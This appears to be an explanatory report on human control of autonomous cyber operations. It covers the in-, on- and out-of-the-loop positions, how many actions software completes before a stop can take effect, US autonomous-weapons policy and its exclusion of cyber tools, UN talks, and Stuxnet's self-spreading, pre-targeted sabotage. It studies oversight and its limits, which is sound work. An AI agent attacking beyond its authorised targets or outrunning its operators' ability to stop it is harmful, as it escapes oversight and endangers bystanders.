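# Human control of autonomous cyber operations: in, on and out of the loop

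## The three positions a human can hold, and how they apply to cyber operations

An autonomous cyber operation is an attack on computer networks, or a defence of them, in which software carries out at least some of the steps without waiting for a person. The software ranges from programs that follow fixed instructions to AI agents, which use an AI model to plan and carry out a series of actions with tools such as a command line or a web browser. Most of the lawyers, military planners and engineers who discuss how much control people keep over such software use terms from the debate about lethal autonomous weapons, where a person is "in the loop", "on the loop" or "out of the loop".

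The loop is the cycle in which a system takes in information, decides and acts. The term comes from control engineering. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) traces the phrase "a human in the loop" to a 1965 NASA review. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) examines how operators supervise undersea vehicles that do part of the work themselves.

### The definitions

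The definitions that later writers still cite come from an advocacy group that wanted a ban on autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), written with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, sorts robotic weapons by the part a person plays when the weapon selects a target and delivers force:

- With a human in the loop, the weapon can do these things only on a human command.
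- With a human on the loop, the weapon does them by itself, under the oversight of an operator who can override it.
- With the human out of the loop, the weapon does them without any human input or interaction.

The armed drones of 2012 belonged to the in-the-loop group, since a person made the final decision to fire. (The US Department of Defense has its own terms for roughly the same positions, as Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) sets out.)

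Some weapons have a human supervisor who can do very little. Human Rights Watch quotes the writer Peter Singer as saying that the operator of the C-RAM, an American gun system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar shells, has about half a second to override it. The group therefore used "fully autonomous" both for weapons with nobody on the loop and for weapons whose supervision is too limited to count. Scharre and Horowitz's *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2015) similarly defines "out of the loop" as a state in which humans are unable to intervene.

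The practical test is better for software, which can do a lot in half a second. A person is in the loop if the system cannot take a given action until that person approves it. A person is on the loop if the system acts by itself while the person watches and can veto or stop it. People are out of the loop if nobody can in practice intervene before the effect occurs, even if somebody is watching a screen.

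### Attack, defence and the area between them

An offensive cyber operation enters, spies on, disrupts or damages someone else's computer systems. A defensive one detects and answers threats, normally inside the defender's network, for example by blocking an address, disconnecting an infected laptop or resetting a stolen password. Strike-back lies between the two. It responds to an attack by reaching outside the defender's network to act on the apparent source. Its users may regard it as defence, but it carries the risks of an offensive operation.

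Those risks depend largely on attribution, which means establishing which machine, group or state is behind an operation. Attribution is often slow and uncertain because attackers commonly route their traffic through other people's computers. A defensive program that blocks the wrong address temporarily cuts off a legitimate user, but a program that strikes back at that address may damage a hospital server the attacker had broken into.

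The weapons definitions need some adjustment for cyber operations. Human Rights Watch was writing about robots that fire on people and objects, and most cyber operations involve nothing resembling force. Software may copy a mailbox, lock a database or switch off a pump. A single operation can also take thousands of small steps, only a few of which affect the victim. Analysts therefore need to specify which action they mean before asking whether a human is in, on or out of the loop.

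### Automation and autonomy

Security companies use "automated" and "autonomous" almost interchangeably, but roboticists distinguish between them. Noel Sharkey, whose account Human Rights Watch adopted, describes an automatic robot as one that runs through a pre-programmed sequence in a structured setting, such as an arm that paints cars. An autonomous robot also follows a program, but it works in open, unstructured surroundings and uses sensor data to adjust its movements.

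Mayoral-Vilches (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, distinguishes autonomy from automation differently. He argues that automation can also cope with complicated surroundings, and that a system is autonomous when it adapts to situations its designers never programmed. In his example of a website test, an older scanner crawls the site and flags whatever matches a list of known flaws, while an AI agent decides which parts of the site look promising, writes an attack for them, runs it and interprets the result.

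The difference matters for human control because a person can read the scanner's list of checks before starting it. With the agent, they can set limits beforehand but cannot list the steps it will take.

Scharre and Horowitz treat the relationship between human and machine, the complexity of the machine and the type of decision as independent dimensions of autonomy. A landmine and a toaster, for example, are both simple devices that run without human intervention once someone has activated them, but their risks are very different. A machine's complexity also doesn't determine where the person stands during a cyber operation. A sophisticated AI agent can wait for approval before every command, and a crude program that copies itself from computer to computer can spread with nobody able to recall it.

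XBOW, an AI system that searches for security flaws, reached the top of a leaderboard on HackerOne, a platform through which researchers report such flaws to companies. Its makers described it as fully autonomous and needing no human input. Mayoral-Vilches points out that their own security team reviewed the findings before submitting them, and he concludes that XBOW is only semi-autonomous, because a person who can veto the result at any point is part of the system. His employer also builds security agents, and his judgement that no fully autonomous one existed dates from 2025. It seems safer to conclude only that people were in the loop for submitting reports. The review doesn't show whether they were in, on or out of the loop while the software was scanning and attacking.

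### The label depends on which loop is meant

The same difficulty arises with the AMRAAM, a medium-range air-to-air missile from 1991, which is the example used in *What does having a person “in the loop” actually mean?*, a training card produced in collaboration with the British defence laboratory Dstl. The pilot finds an aircraft on radar, establishes that it is hostile and releases the missile. The missile then flies to a pre-set volume of space, switches on its own radar, detects the aircraft and calculates how to intercept it. The pilot is in the loop for the launch but out of it for the guidance.

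DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, illustrates the problem with adaptive cruise control, which brakes and accelerates a car to keep a set distance from the vehicle ahead. A driver who steers and sets the cruise control is in the loop if the process in question is driving the car. If the process is managing speed and distance, the same driver, doing the same things, is only on the loop.

Cyber operations make it especially easy to confuse human control of one decision with control of another. Suppose an officer approves a campaign against an adversary's military supply network, and software then picks each machine to enter. The officer is in the loop for the campaign. For the choice of machines, she is on the loop if she can follow the choices and halt them in time, and out of the loop if she cannot. A defence ministry could truthfully announce that a human was in the loop even if no human had looked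 at any of the machines. People don't even agree on how to classify someone who gives only the initial order. DiNapoli notes that Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former NATO secretary general, considers that person out of the loop.

Scharre and Horowitz conclude that calling a machine "autonomous" is meaningless without naming the task. For a cyber operation, it helps to separate five decisions. The table illustrates them with an invented operation in which a state wants to copy shipping records from a smuggling network's computers.

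| Decision | What it settles | What happens in the invented case | Position of the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | The result that the operation is meant to achieve | An officer orders the copying of the records | In the loop |
| Target | The machines, accounts or networks to act on | Software picks machines from an approved range and enters each after two minutes unless an operator vetoes it | On the loop |
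| Method | The technique for getting in and moving around | Software picks a flaw and exploits it within milliseconds | Out of the loop |
| Execution | Whether and when to take the step that has the intended effect | The copying waits for the officer's approval | In the loop |
| Stopping | When the operation ends | Software shuts itself down after 48 hours, and the operator can end it sooner | On the loop |

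The stopping decision affects the others, because an operator is on the loop for the choice of targets only while able to veto or halt that choice. An operator who loses the connection to the software is therefore out of the loop for targets as well as for stopping, and remains in the loop only for the copying, which cannot start without approval. Positions can also change during an operation for more ordinary reasons, such as a night shift with fewer staff.

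The officer's order in the table is an advance authorisation, a human decision made before the system runs that fixes its permitted targets, actions, duration and limits. Such an authorisation may be tight (three named servers, read-only access, until Friday) or so loose that it leaves nearly every decision to the software. How tight it is has to be established separately from the position people hold once the software is running, because software that nobody can recall is less dangerous if it can act only on three named servers.

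### Before and after the loop

Some military writers treat the early decision as a separate position. *Humans and Their Impact on Cyber Agility* (Phister, 2012), a paper from the US Air Force Research Laboratory, describes four ways people can relate to a cyber command-and-control system. Such a system is the arrangement of staff, equipment and procedures through which a commander directs an operation. The paper illustrates the four ways with the alert levels that the US military sets for its networks.

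A human before the loop works over days to months, predicting what may happen and preparing courses of action for each alert level. A human on the loop works over minutes to hours. The system runs until it reaches a decision point, waits for the person to decide, and then continues by itself. A human in the loop manages changes as they happen, within milliseconds to seconds. After the loop, people assess how well the whole process went.

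Sources define these terms differently. Phister uses "on the loop" for a human whose decision the system waits for, which is closer to what Human Rights Watch calls "in the loop". A promise of "a human on the loop" may therefore mean different things in different documents.

Phister's main claim is that direct human involvement slows cyber operations down. He argues that in a fast engagement, a human in the loop could have catastrophic effects on the mission, since nobody can think and act in milliseconds. In a slower one, with minutes or hours to act, the effect could be minimal. These are postulates that Phister did not test, and the values in his charts are illustrative. He also judges operations by their agility, the capacity to cope with changing circumstances, but a very agile defence can still disconnect the wrong people.

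The two added positions are still useful. Advance authorisation happens before the loop. Review after the loop comes too late to prevent an effect, but it can lead to tighter limits the next time.

### How much happens before a stop

Phister's argument about speed can be put into figures. What matters is the intervention time: the time a person needs to notice an action, decide on it and make a stop command take effect. If the software works at a steady pace, then

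actions completed before a stop = action rate × intervention time.

In a hypothetical example, software carries out 2 actions a second. The operator takes 60 seconds to notice that something is wrong and 20 seconds to decide, and the stop command takes another 10 seconds to reach the software. The intervention time is 90 seconds, so the software completes 2 × 90 = 180 actions before it halts.

Now suppose the whole task has only 150 actions. The software finishes after 75 seconds, and the stop command arrives 15 seconds later, too late to prevent any of them. The operator is out of the loop for this task, despite having the same screen and stop button as before.

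Requiring a person to approve each action slows the software down. If each approval takes 5 minutes and the person handles them one at a time, the software can carry out at most 12 actions an hour, against 7,200 when it runs freely. The 180 actions would take 15 hours. That delay may be acceptable in an intelligence operation that lasts months, but a defender could lose the network in the meantime. Keeping up the original pace with 5-minute checks would take 600 reviewers working at the same time. An organisation under pressure is more likely to approve actions in batches, and a single 5-minute approval for 100 actions leaves 3 seconds for each.

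The calculation counts actions but does not measure harm. One erased disk may do more harm than 180 failed login attempts. The calculation also assumes a constant rate. Software that copies itself speeds up as it spreads, so using its starting rate gives too low a figure.

Still, it points to two things designers can change, the software's speed and the operator's intervention time. If the software took one action every 9 seconds, the same operator would stop it after 10 actions. Better alarms could shorten the intervention time, though noticing the problem may remain the hard part. Supervisors of automated systems have "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do" (National Research Council, *Supervisory Control Systems*, 1983), and 60 seconds may be optimistic for someone who has watched an uneventful screen all night. The concern is familiar from weapons. *Autonomous Weapons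 and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) examined the potential for catastrophic accidents with weapons that choose their own targets.

### Meaningful human control

An operator who approves every action may still control very little if, for instance, the screen shows only a network address and a button. The proposed standard of meaningful human control requires human involvement to be informed and effective, not merely formal. The British NGO Article 36 made the phrase central to the weapons debate through a series of papers, according to *Filling the Empty Box* (Amoroso and Tamburrini, 2019).

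In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, Horowitz and Scharre (2015) identify three components of such control. First, operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. Second, they know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that the action is lawful. Third, the weapon is designed and tested, and its operators are trained, so that they can control it effectively.

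Supporters of meaningful human control consider the loop labels insufficient because they describe a person's position but not what that person knows or can do. DiNapoli wants the Department of Defense to stop using the labels to evaluate AI and to make meaningful human control the guiding standard for its use in targeting. He objects that it is hard to say where a loop begins and ends, and that the labels set no threshold for the quality of human involvement. He also argues that they distract from the people who shape a system during its development, and encourage policymakers to add a person to the process as a remedy. Jeffrey Thurnher, another US Army lawyer and an advocate of autonomous weapons, shares part of this view. Human Rights Watch cites his warning that oversight fails when the operator is a "rubber stamp". Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate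 checking, makes that more likely.

The standard has a weakness of its own, which is that its supporters do not agree on its content. Amoroso and Tamburrini called it "little more than an empty box" and tried to fill it. Human control, they argue, should act as a fail-safe when a weapon malfunctions, keep someone accountable, and leave decisions about people's lives and property to a moral agent. They then adapt a scale from Sharkey with five levels:

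1. A human selects the target and starts the attack.
2. A program suggests targets and a human chooses among them.
3. A program selects the target and a human must approve it.
4. A program selects and attacks, and a human supervisor can abort.
5. A program does both on the basis of a mission that people defined at activation.

Levels 1 and 2 would be the default, and states would have to agree on exceptions. Level 3 could suffice where people had chosen the target during planning and only needed to confirm that nothing had changed. Level 4 might be acceptable for purely defensive systems.

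This scale is finer than the loop labels, since levels 1 to 3 all put a human in the loop. A person who chooses among several targets does more than one who confirms the only target offered. Amoroso and Tamburrini wrote about weapons, but their reasoning applies reasonably well to cyber operations. By that reasoning, software could probably block intruders inside its owner's network under supervision, but striking back would require much more human control.

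A post on the Humanitarian Law & Policy blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which does not represent the ICRC's position, argues that software is itself a means of human control, so a person need not always be present while the system runs. On this view, people wrote the decision process, so the choice is between a human decision made live and one made earlier and encoded. The operation must follow the commander's intent and the law, which "may or may not require that a human remain in or on the loop". The argument is persuasive for a program with a fixed list of targets, but less so for software that works out its own steps. When a reader objected that programmers cannot anticipate what a learning machine will learn, the reply was that developers would have to constrain the range of learned behaviour and verify it in advance. That would be difficult for an AI agent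 that writes new attacks as it goes.

Amoroso and Tamburrini raise a related objection to what they call the Dutch or "wider loop" approach, under which commanders exercise control when they plan an attack. They argue that planning works for targets known beforehand but helps little when a weapon searches for targets by itself or when conditions change after its activation. Computer networks change constantly, and Mayoral-Vilches describes hourly changes as programmers release new code and defenders respond. A server that belonged to the adversary when an officer signed the authorisation may have a different owner by the time the software reaches it. A short-lived authorisation reduces this risk, as does a fresh check of the target immediately before execution.

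## The Pentagon's autonomous weapons directive and its exclusion of cyber operations

The United States has had an official policy on autonomous weapons since November 2012, when the Deputy Secretary of Defense signed DoD Directive 3000.09. The directive sets rules for how the Department of Defense designs, tests and uses such weapons. The first version, the department's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), stayed in force until *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) replaced it in January 2023. Neither version applies to cyber operations.

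The exclusion is easy to miss because people often cite the directive as if it were the American position on human control in general. The directive is also an obvious starting point for anyone writing similar rules for software that attacks networks.

### What the directive requires

The directive classifies a weapon by who selects its targets. Once activated, an autonomous weapon system can select and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon system is intended to engage only targets that an operator has selected, individually or as a "specific target group". Such a group has to be discrete, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks rather than all tanks of a certain model.

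A semi-autonomous weapon may still find and track possible targets, rank the ones an operator has selected, time the shot and steer itself to the target. The AMRAAM missile described earlier probably belongs in this category, since the pilot picks the target aircraft before the missile takes over.

The directive also defines a subcategory of "operator-supervised" autonomous weapons, whose operators can step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. This is close to having a human on the loop. Paul Scharre led the working group that drafted the 2012 version, and he annotated its successor in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023). His papers with Horowitz use much the same categories.

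The directive requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." More specific duties support this requirement. Testers must try the weapon under realistic conditions, against an adversary who adapts. The weapon must complete its engagements within the time and area the commander intended, and otherwise break off or ask the operator for input. Trained operators need an interface that shows the system's status and gives them clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Lawyers must also review the weapon.

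Some autonomous weapons also need a senior review. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve the weapon before formal development starts. It needs a second approval before operational use, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research and engineering. In this second review, the officials check, among other things, that programmers can change the system fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. A substantial change to the weapon's algorithms, missions or intended targets requires a new review.

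Four kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases and crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, and that fire only at equipment such as incoming missiles
- operator-supervised weapons that protect deployed uncrewed vehicles in a similar way
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force (meaning force without a physical strike) against equipment

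In cases of urgent military need, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review for other weapons too.

It is hard to say how much the review has restrained anyone. In 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. Either no proposed weapon met the criteria or any that did had received a waiver. The review may also have discouraged people from proposing such weapons, since some department leaders took it for a bureaucratic barrier, according to Lawfare.

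### No requirement for a human in the loop

The directive does not require a human in the loop for every use of force, though many people believe it does. A former official whose Pentagon office worked on the 2023 version wrote in War on the Rocks that the original was misunderstood on all sides. Advocacy groups seemed to think that the department was stockpiling killer robots, while many people inside the department thought that autonomous weapons were prohibited.

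The definitions alone rule out the second reading, because they cover weapons that select and engage targets without further human input. The senior review is a procedure for approving such weapons. The directive doesn't require supervision either, since operator-supervised weapons are only one part of the autonomous category. DiNapoli, citing the military ethicist Joseph Chapa, notes that Department of Defense policy never mentions the loop. The White House has used the term for nuclear weapons, in a 2024 framework that prohibited agencies from using AI to remove a human "in the loop" from actions critical to the president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons.

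"Appropriate levels of human judgment" is deliberately vague. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) cites a 2016 statement by American diplomats that the right level changes with the environment in which a weapon operates. It also depends on the weapon's function, the time available and how the weapon might fail. A commander can exercise judgment when planning an attack and then let the weapon carry it out. In this report's terms, the directive accepts advance authorisation as a possible substitute for live approval.

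In Tan's reading, the US military does not currently authorise the deployment of any fully autonomous offensive weapon, though he adds that the department has not directly said so. If he is right, this reflects which weapons have been approved so far, and it could change without any change to the directive.

### What the cyber exclusion covers

The 2012 version of the directive did not apply to "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace systems for cyberspace operations". The 2023 version excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities", which it does not define. The new phrase is arguably broader because it omits "for cyberspace operations". Both versions also exclude mines, unguided munitions and unarmed platforms.

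The directive does require designers to protect autonomous weapons against hacking and to test that protection. It also covers non-kinetic force, and the 2012 version gives "some forms of electronic attack" as an example, a category that includes jamming. A system that chooses which enemy radars to jam therefore comes under the directive, but a program that chooses which radars to disable with malicious code does not, even if the result is the same for the radar's users.

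The exclusion seems to have been made for practical reasons. Vignard's *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2017), a paper from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), cites people familiar with the directive's development who described the exclusion as a pragmatic decision, not one based on a principle about where the category of autonomous weapons ends. The special problems of cyber operations would have delayed a policy that the department urgently needed for its robots.

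This account is plausible, although it comes from a footnote and the people in it are anonymous. But it explains only the 2012 decision. The department had ten years to work on those special problems before it reissued the directive, and it still kept the exclusion.

### Whether the definitions would fit a cyber tool

If the department deleted the exclusion and changed nothing else, the directive would still cover only weapon systems that apply force, lethal or non-lethal. Software that copies shipping records applies no force in any ordinary sense, so most espionage would remain outside the directive, as would most defensive software that blocks intruders in its owner's network.

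The definitions would work better for software that destroys or disables things. The table applies them to four hypothetical tools, none of which defends a base or a vehicle.

| Invented tool | Likely category | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Erases three servers that an operator named | Semi-autonomous | Not needed |
| Searches for and shuts down any machine that runs a certain controller program | Autonomous, because a type of machine is not a specific target group | Probably not needed, if the effect is non-lethal, non-kinetic and limited to equipment |
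| Does the same to controllers that operate the gates of a dam | Autonomous | Needed, because people could drown |
| Copies any mailbox that it judges interesting | Outside the definitions | Not needed |

The second row is perhaps the most surprising, because a tool that picks its own targets and disables them all could avoid the senior review. It fits the exemption for non-lethal, non-kinetic force fairly well. Deleting the exclusion would therefore change less than it seems. The general duties on testing, legal review and human judgment would apply to such a tool, but the three senior officials might never review it.

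Some of these duties would be easy to apply to cyber operations. A cyber operation has no useful geographic area, but an officer can replace the area with a list of network addresses and set an expiry date. The definition of operator supervision requires that operators be able to intervene before unacceptable damage occurs, which is stricter than only requiring someone to watch. The operator in the earlier example needs 90 seconds to stop software that takes two actions a second. If each action erased a disk, the software would count as operator-supervised only if losing 180 disks were acceptable.

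The 2012 version also required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to ensure that a weapon that lost communications did not start selecting new targets. This rule, which is missing from the 2023 version, would suit cyber operations well because intruding software often loses contact with its operator, for instance when a defender blocks the connection.

Other parts of the directive would fit cyber operations badly. To reach one server, software may have to break into several others, some of which belong to people with no part in the conflict. The directive defines target selection as identifying targets "for engagement", and it's unclear whether a machine that the software only passes through is a target. If it isn't, the software could choose every machine on the route and still count as semi-autonomous.

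Tan describes a related problem with a drone swarm. A brigade launches the swarm at a particular formation of tanks that aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered, and it is unclear whether the drones may search the area for tanks that seem to have belonged to the formation. The same uncertainty arises when software is permitted to attack "the adversary's logistics network" and somebody adds or moves a machine.

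The testing rules would be the hardest to apply to cyber operations. An attack that relies on an unknown flaw stops working once the software's maker fixes the flaw, which can happen before two rounds of review are complete. The directive also calls for tests of each new or revised "operating state" after a change to a weapon. This is feasible for a missile with a few modes, but an AI agent that writes new attack code during an operation may do things that no tester has seen. These are presumably some of the problems that the drafters wanted to avoid in 2012 by excluding cyber operations.

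### What governs American cyber operations instead

A separate series of presidential orders governs who may approve a cyber operation. In October 2012, a month before the weapons directive appeared, President Obama signed Presidential Policy Directive 20 (PPD-20). It was secret, but the *Guardian* published the text in June 2013 after Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, leaked it.

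PPD-20 required the president's specific approval for any cyber operation reasonably likely to have "significant consequences". These included loss of life, major damage to property, retaliation against the United States and serious harm to its foreign policy or economy. The defence secretary could take emergency defensive action against an imminent or ongoing attack if there was no time to ask the president.

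President Trump replaced PPD-20 in 2018 with National Security Presidential Memorandum 13 (NSPM-13), which remains classified. Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's chief lawyer, said in a March 2020 speech that it allows the president to delegate well-defined authorities to the defence secretary, who can then order time-sensitive military operations in cyberspace. The press reported in 2022 that the Biden administration was revising the memorandum. It is uncertain whether a later order has replaced NSPM-13.

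Judging by what is public, these rules determine who must approve an operation but not how much the software may decide afterwards. Under PPD-20, an operation against a power station would have needed the president's approval whether a team typed every command by hand or an AI agent chose the machines and methods, because either was likely to have significant consequences. Once he had approved, the approval rules did not distinguish between the two. NSPM-13 appears to let officials at a lower level give approval, which speeds up the process but does not specify what role people have while the software runs.

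The approval rules may still limit autonomy indirectly. An official who must judge an operation's likely consequences needs some idea of what the software will do, and that is harder to predict when an agent works out its own steps. A cautious official might insist on a short list of targets or a human check before the final step. The classified part of the rules and the orders for individual operations may also contain such conditions. American forces must also follow the law of armed conflict when it applies. However, none of these is a public standard for human control of cyber operations like the one the directive sets for weapons.

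### The changes of 2026

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new edition of its joint targeting doctrine, the official procedures by which the armed forces decide what to attack. The Pentagon did not announce it, but Bloomberg reviewed the document in June, and NDTV carried the report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A new chapter on the future describes current practice as "human in the loop", with a person initiating each action. It predicts a move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would put humans on the loop rather than in it. It adds that the speed of future warfare and the progress of adversaries may require "completely autonomous systems".

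The same document warns the armed forces not to rely too heavily on AI output without human oversight, and it holds commanders responsible for priorities, effects and timing whatever tools they use. It calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not supply them.

A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department "ensures that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI technologies do not select or strike targets autonomously. This doesn't quite contradict the doctrine, because the reply is about the present and the chapter is about the future. But the official did not explain which decisions are critical, so the claim about keeping a human in the loop could remain true even if people approved only the campaign and AI chose the targets.

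The doctrine may matter more for cyber operations than the directive, whose requirement for human judgment does not cover them. DiNapoli quotes an earlier edition of the doctrine that defines targeting as selecting and prioritising targets and matching "the appropriate response" to them. The targets can be persons, places or things, which is broad enough to include a server. A shift in the doctrine to human monitoring could therefore apply to cyber operations.

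On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed another memorandum, NSPM-11. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reports that it ordered the defence secretary to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and to review it every year after that. The deadline for the update was therefore 3 September.

The CSIS paper argues that the update should change the definition of an autonomous weapon. Software increasingly combines sensor data, assigns targets and determines when to strike, but readers tend to associate the term "autonomous weapon" with the drone or missile that delivers the force. The paper proposes to include any agent that can select and engage targets once activated, whether it sits inside a munition or runs as software that commands one. The directive would then cover everything whose actions "can lead to a kill or to destruction".

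Read literally, this definition would cover a program that destroys industrial machinery but not one that steals documents. But the paper is mainly about software that directs drones and other weapons, and it doesn't discuss the cyber exclusion. A drafter could adopt its definition and keep the exclusion, and hacking tools would still not be covered.

It is unclear whether the department has issued the revised directive and whether the exclusion of cyber operations remains. The Pentagon was also expected to publish a cyber strategy in September 2026, but it is unclear whether it has done so and whether the strategy limits what autonomous software may do.

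The Pentagon still seems to think of autonomy mostly in terms of vehicles. On 30 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command. Its mission is to build and sustain "unmanned capabilities", and it should reach initial operational capability by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The memo that Vincent describes concerns military drones. It is weak evidence about the directive, but nothing in it suggests that the Pentagon now puts cyber operations in the same category as unmanned vehicles.

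### Separate talks at the United Nations

Diplomats have divided the subject similarly. Vignard found in 2017 that the UN's talks on autonomous weapons and on cyber security had virtually no participants in common, and that different sections of each foreign ministry usually followed the two sets of talks.

The weapons talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular arms. They began in 2014 as annual informal meetings, and in late 2016 the treaty's members set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts. Advocacy groups and outside specialists took part. Much of the discussion was about the law of armed conflict, the legal review of new weapons and meaningful human control.

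The cyber talks go back further, to a resolution that Russia sponsored in 1998. They too used Groups of Governmental Experts, but these were closed meetings of 15 to 25 states, without observers. Groups produced reports in 2010, 2013 and 2015, but the first (2004–2005) and fifth (2016–2017) failed to reach consensus. The groups confirmed that international law applies in cyberspace and recommended norms for responsible behaviour by states. They did not discuss meaningful human control or the duty to review new weapons.

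As a result, autonomous cyber weapons were on neither agenda. The weapons experts agreed that the risks of cyber operations needed further consideration, but they meant risks to autonomous weapons, such as somebody hacking a drone. Vignard warns that diplomats may overlook how the two technologies interact by treating each as if it were developing in isolation. She also points out that both rely on computer code, which is what makes a conventional weapon autonomous.

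Both sets of talks have continued. The UN secretary-general called for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. Tan reported in July 2026 that the main goals had not been met, partly because states disagree on how to define the weapons. The expert group was still discussing draft text in 2025 and was due to report to a review conference of the existing treaty in November 2026, but the outcome is unconfirmed. In the cyber talks, a working group open to all UN members succeeded the closed groups. It ended in July 2025 with an agreement to create a permanent forum, due to start work in 2026. The two processes remain formally separate, so an agreement in one would not automatically apply to the other's subject.

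### Replacing the loop or updating the definitions

DiNapoli and Tan both want clearer American rules but would start in different places. Tan would keep the directive's definitions and make them more precise. He wants the Pentagon to explain how tightly an operator has to define a specific target group, and how to classify AI agents that plan or carry out several steps of an attack. His main reason is that members of Congress cannot oversee autonomous weapons, and companies cannot agree on terms with the military, if they each mean something different by "autonomous".

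CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy* made a similar argument before the last revision. It said the policy did not need a broad rewrite, but noted that officials had begun to use new terms, such as "AI-enabled autonomous systems", without defining them.

DiNapoli would replace the loop labels with meaningful human control, which by his definition generally exists if a human can "understand and shape" the system's outcomes. People can exercise it as designers and testers before deployment, as operators who form part of the system, and as supervisors. Less involvement in one role requires more in another. Similarly, a father who has taught his own child to stop at the road can rely on a verbal instruction, but he may need to hold the hand of a neighbour's child.

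The two proposals differ in how much they would regulate. They do not conflict over the loop labels that DiNapoli wants to abolish, because the directive does not use them. DiNapoli objects that the directive covers only weapon systems and misses the software that finds targets for them. His example is three US Army programs tested together in 2020. TITAN compiled sensor data, Prometheus turned the data into target coordinates and FIRESTORM matched the targets with weapons. The directive did not apply to these programs because none was a weapon system.

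This breadth is an advantage for cyber operations. DiNapoli's test, which he proposes for targeting, can apply to a program that chooses which network to attack, and its logic extends to one that only steals data. Tan's clarifications would not help with either program as long as the directive is limited to weapons that use force.

DiNapoli's standard is weaker on the ability to stop a weapon. Three of the four earlier definitions of meaningful human control he compares require an ability to intervene. He considers this too strict, partly because many states already use defensive weapons that fire faster than people can react. He thinks careful design and testing can make up for the lack of a human at the moment of firing. The ICRC is less sure that control during development and deployment can make up for little or no control once a weapon is selecting targets by itself.

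The ICRC's doubt seems stronger for cyber operations. A gun that shoots down rockets does one thing in one place, and engineers can test it thousands of times, whereas software in someone else's network encounters machines that its designers have never seen. DiNapoli compares the supervisor of a drone swarm to someone making popcorn, who cannot control each kernel but can switch off the microwave when the popcorn starts to burn. Software that has copied itself to other people's computers may have no such switch.

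Tan objects that "meaningful human control" is as ambiguous as "appropriate levels of human judgment". DiNapoli regards the flexibility as a strength and compares it to the "reasonable person" standard that courts use to judge negligence. But that standard acquired its meaning through the many negligence cases that courts have decided in public. Most military cyber operations are secret, so a vague standard would have few chances to become clearer. A rule about targets is easier to check afterwards, because even an inspector working in secret can compare the list of approved machines with those the software entered.

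## Stuxnet: a target fixed in code before release

Stuxnet was a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer, and it carried a description of its target in its code. Security researchers discovered it in June 2010, and by that autumn it had reached about 100,000 computers. Its makers had written it to sabotage only one kind of industrial installation, almost certainly the centrifuges Iran used to enrich uranium at Natanz, and no operator confirmed the target or triggered the sabotage.

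No government had claimed responsibility for the worm by early 2013, according to ABC News' *Cyber Superweapon Stuxnet Even Older Than Thought* (2013). The New York Times had attributed it to the United States and Israel, as part of a campaign that began under President George W. Bush and sped up under President Obama.

### How the worm found its target

The sabotage took place in programmable logic controllers, the small industrial computers that run valves and motors. Engineers program them from ordinary Windows computers, and the ones that mattered were probably offline. For that reason, as Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier* explains, the makers packed everything the sabotage required into the worm itself. The operation went roughly as follows:

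1. The makers introduced the worm at organisations they had chosen. Symantec traced 12,000 infections back to ten initial ones at five organisations, all with a presence in Iran.
2. The worm copied itself through USB sticks and local networks, looking for computers that engineers used to program Siemens controllers.
3. On such a computer, it checked whether the equipment matched the configuration described in its code. One condition was a sufficient number of motor-speed regulators from two particular manufacturers.
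4. If the equipment matched, the worm altered the controller's program and hid the change from the plant's staff.

An early version of Stuxnet interfered with the gas pressure in the centrifuges, while a later one changed their speed. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, describe the later version's repeating cycle: a 15-minute attack, a pause of about 27 days, a 50-minute attack and another pause of about 27 days.

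People were out of the loop for these steps because Stuxnet's makers had no connection to the controllers. A person would have had plenty of time to approve each step, so Phister's argument that humans are too slow for cyber operations doesn't explain this case.

### Infected computers and intended victims

Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers by 29 September 2010, around 60% of them in Iran. It observed infections in more than 155 countries. The count included only computers that could contact the makers' servers, so the real number was probably higher.

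The worm had far fewer intended targets than the number of computers it infected. The plant held 8,692 centrifuges at its peak in November 2009, arranged in 53 groups of 164 called cascades. If we assume that one controller ran the motors of each cascade, the worm infected nearly 1,900 computers for every controller its makers wanted to alter.

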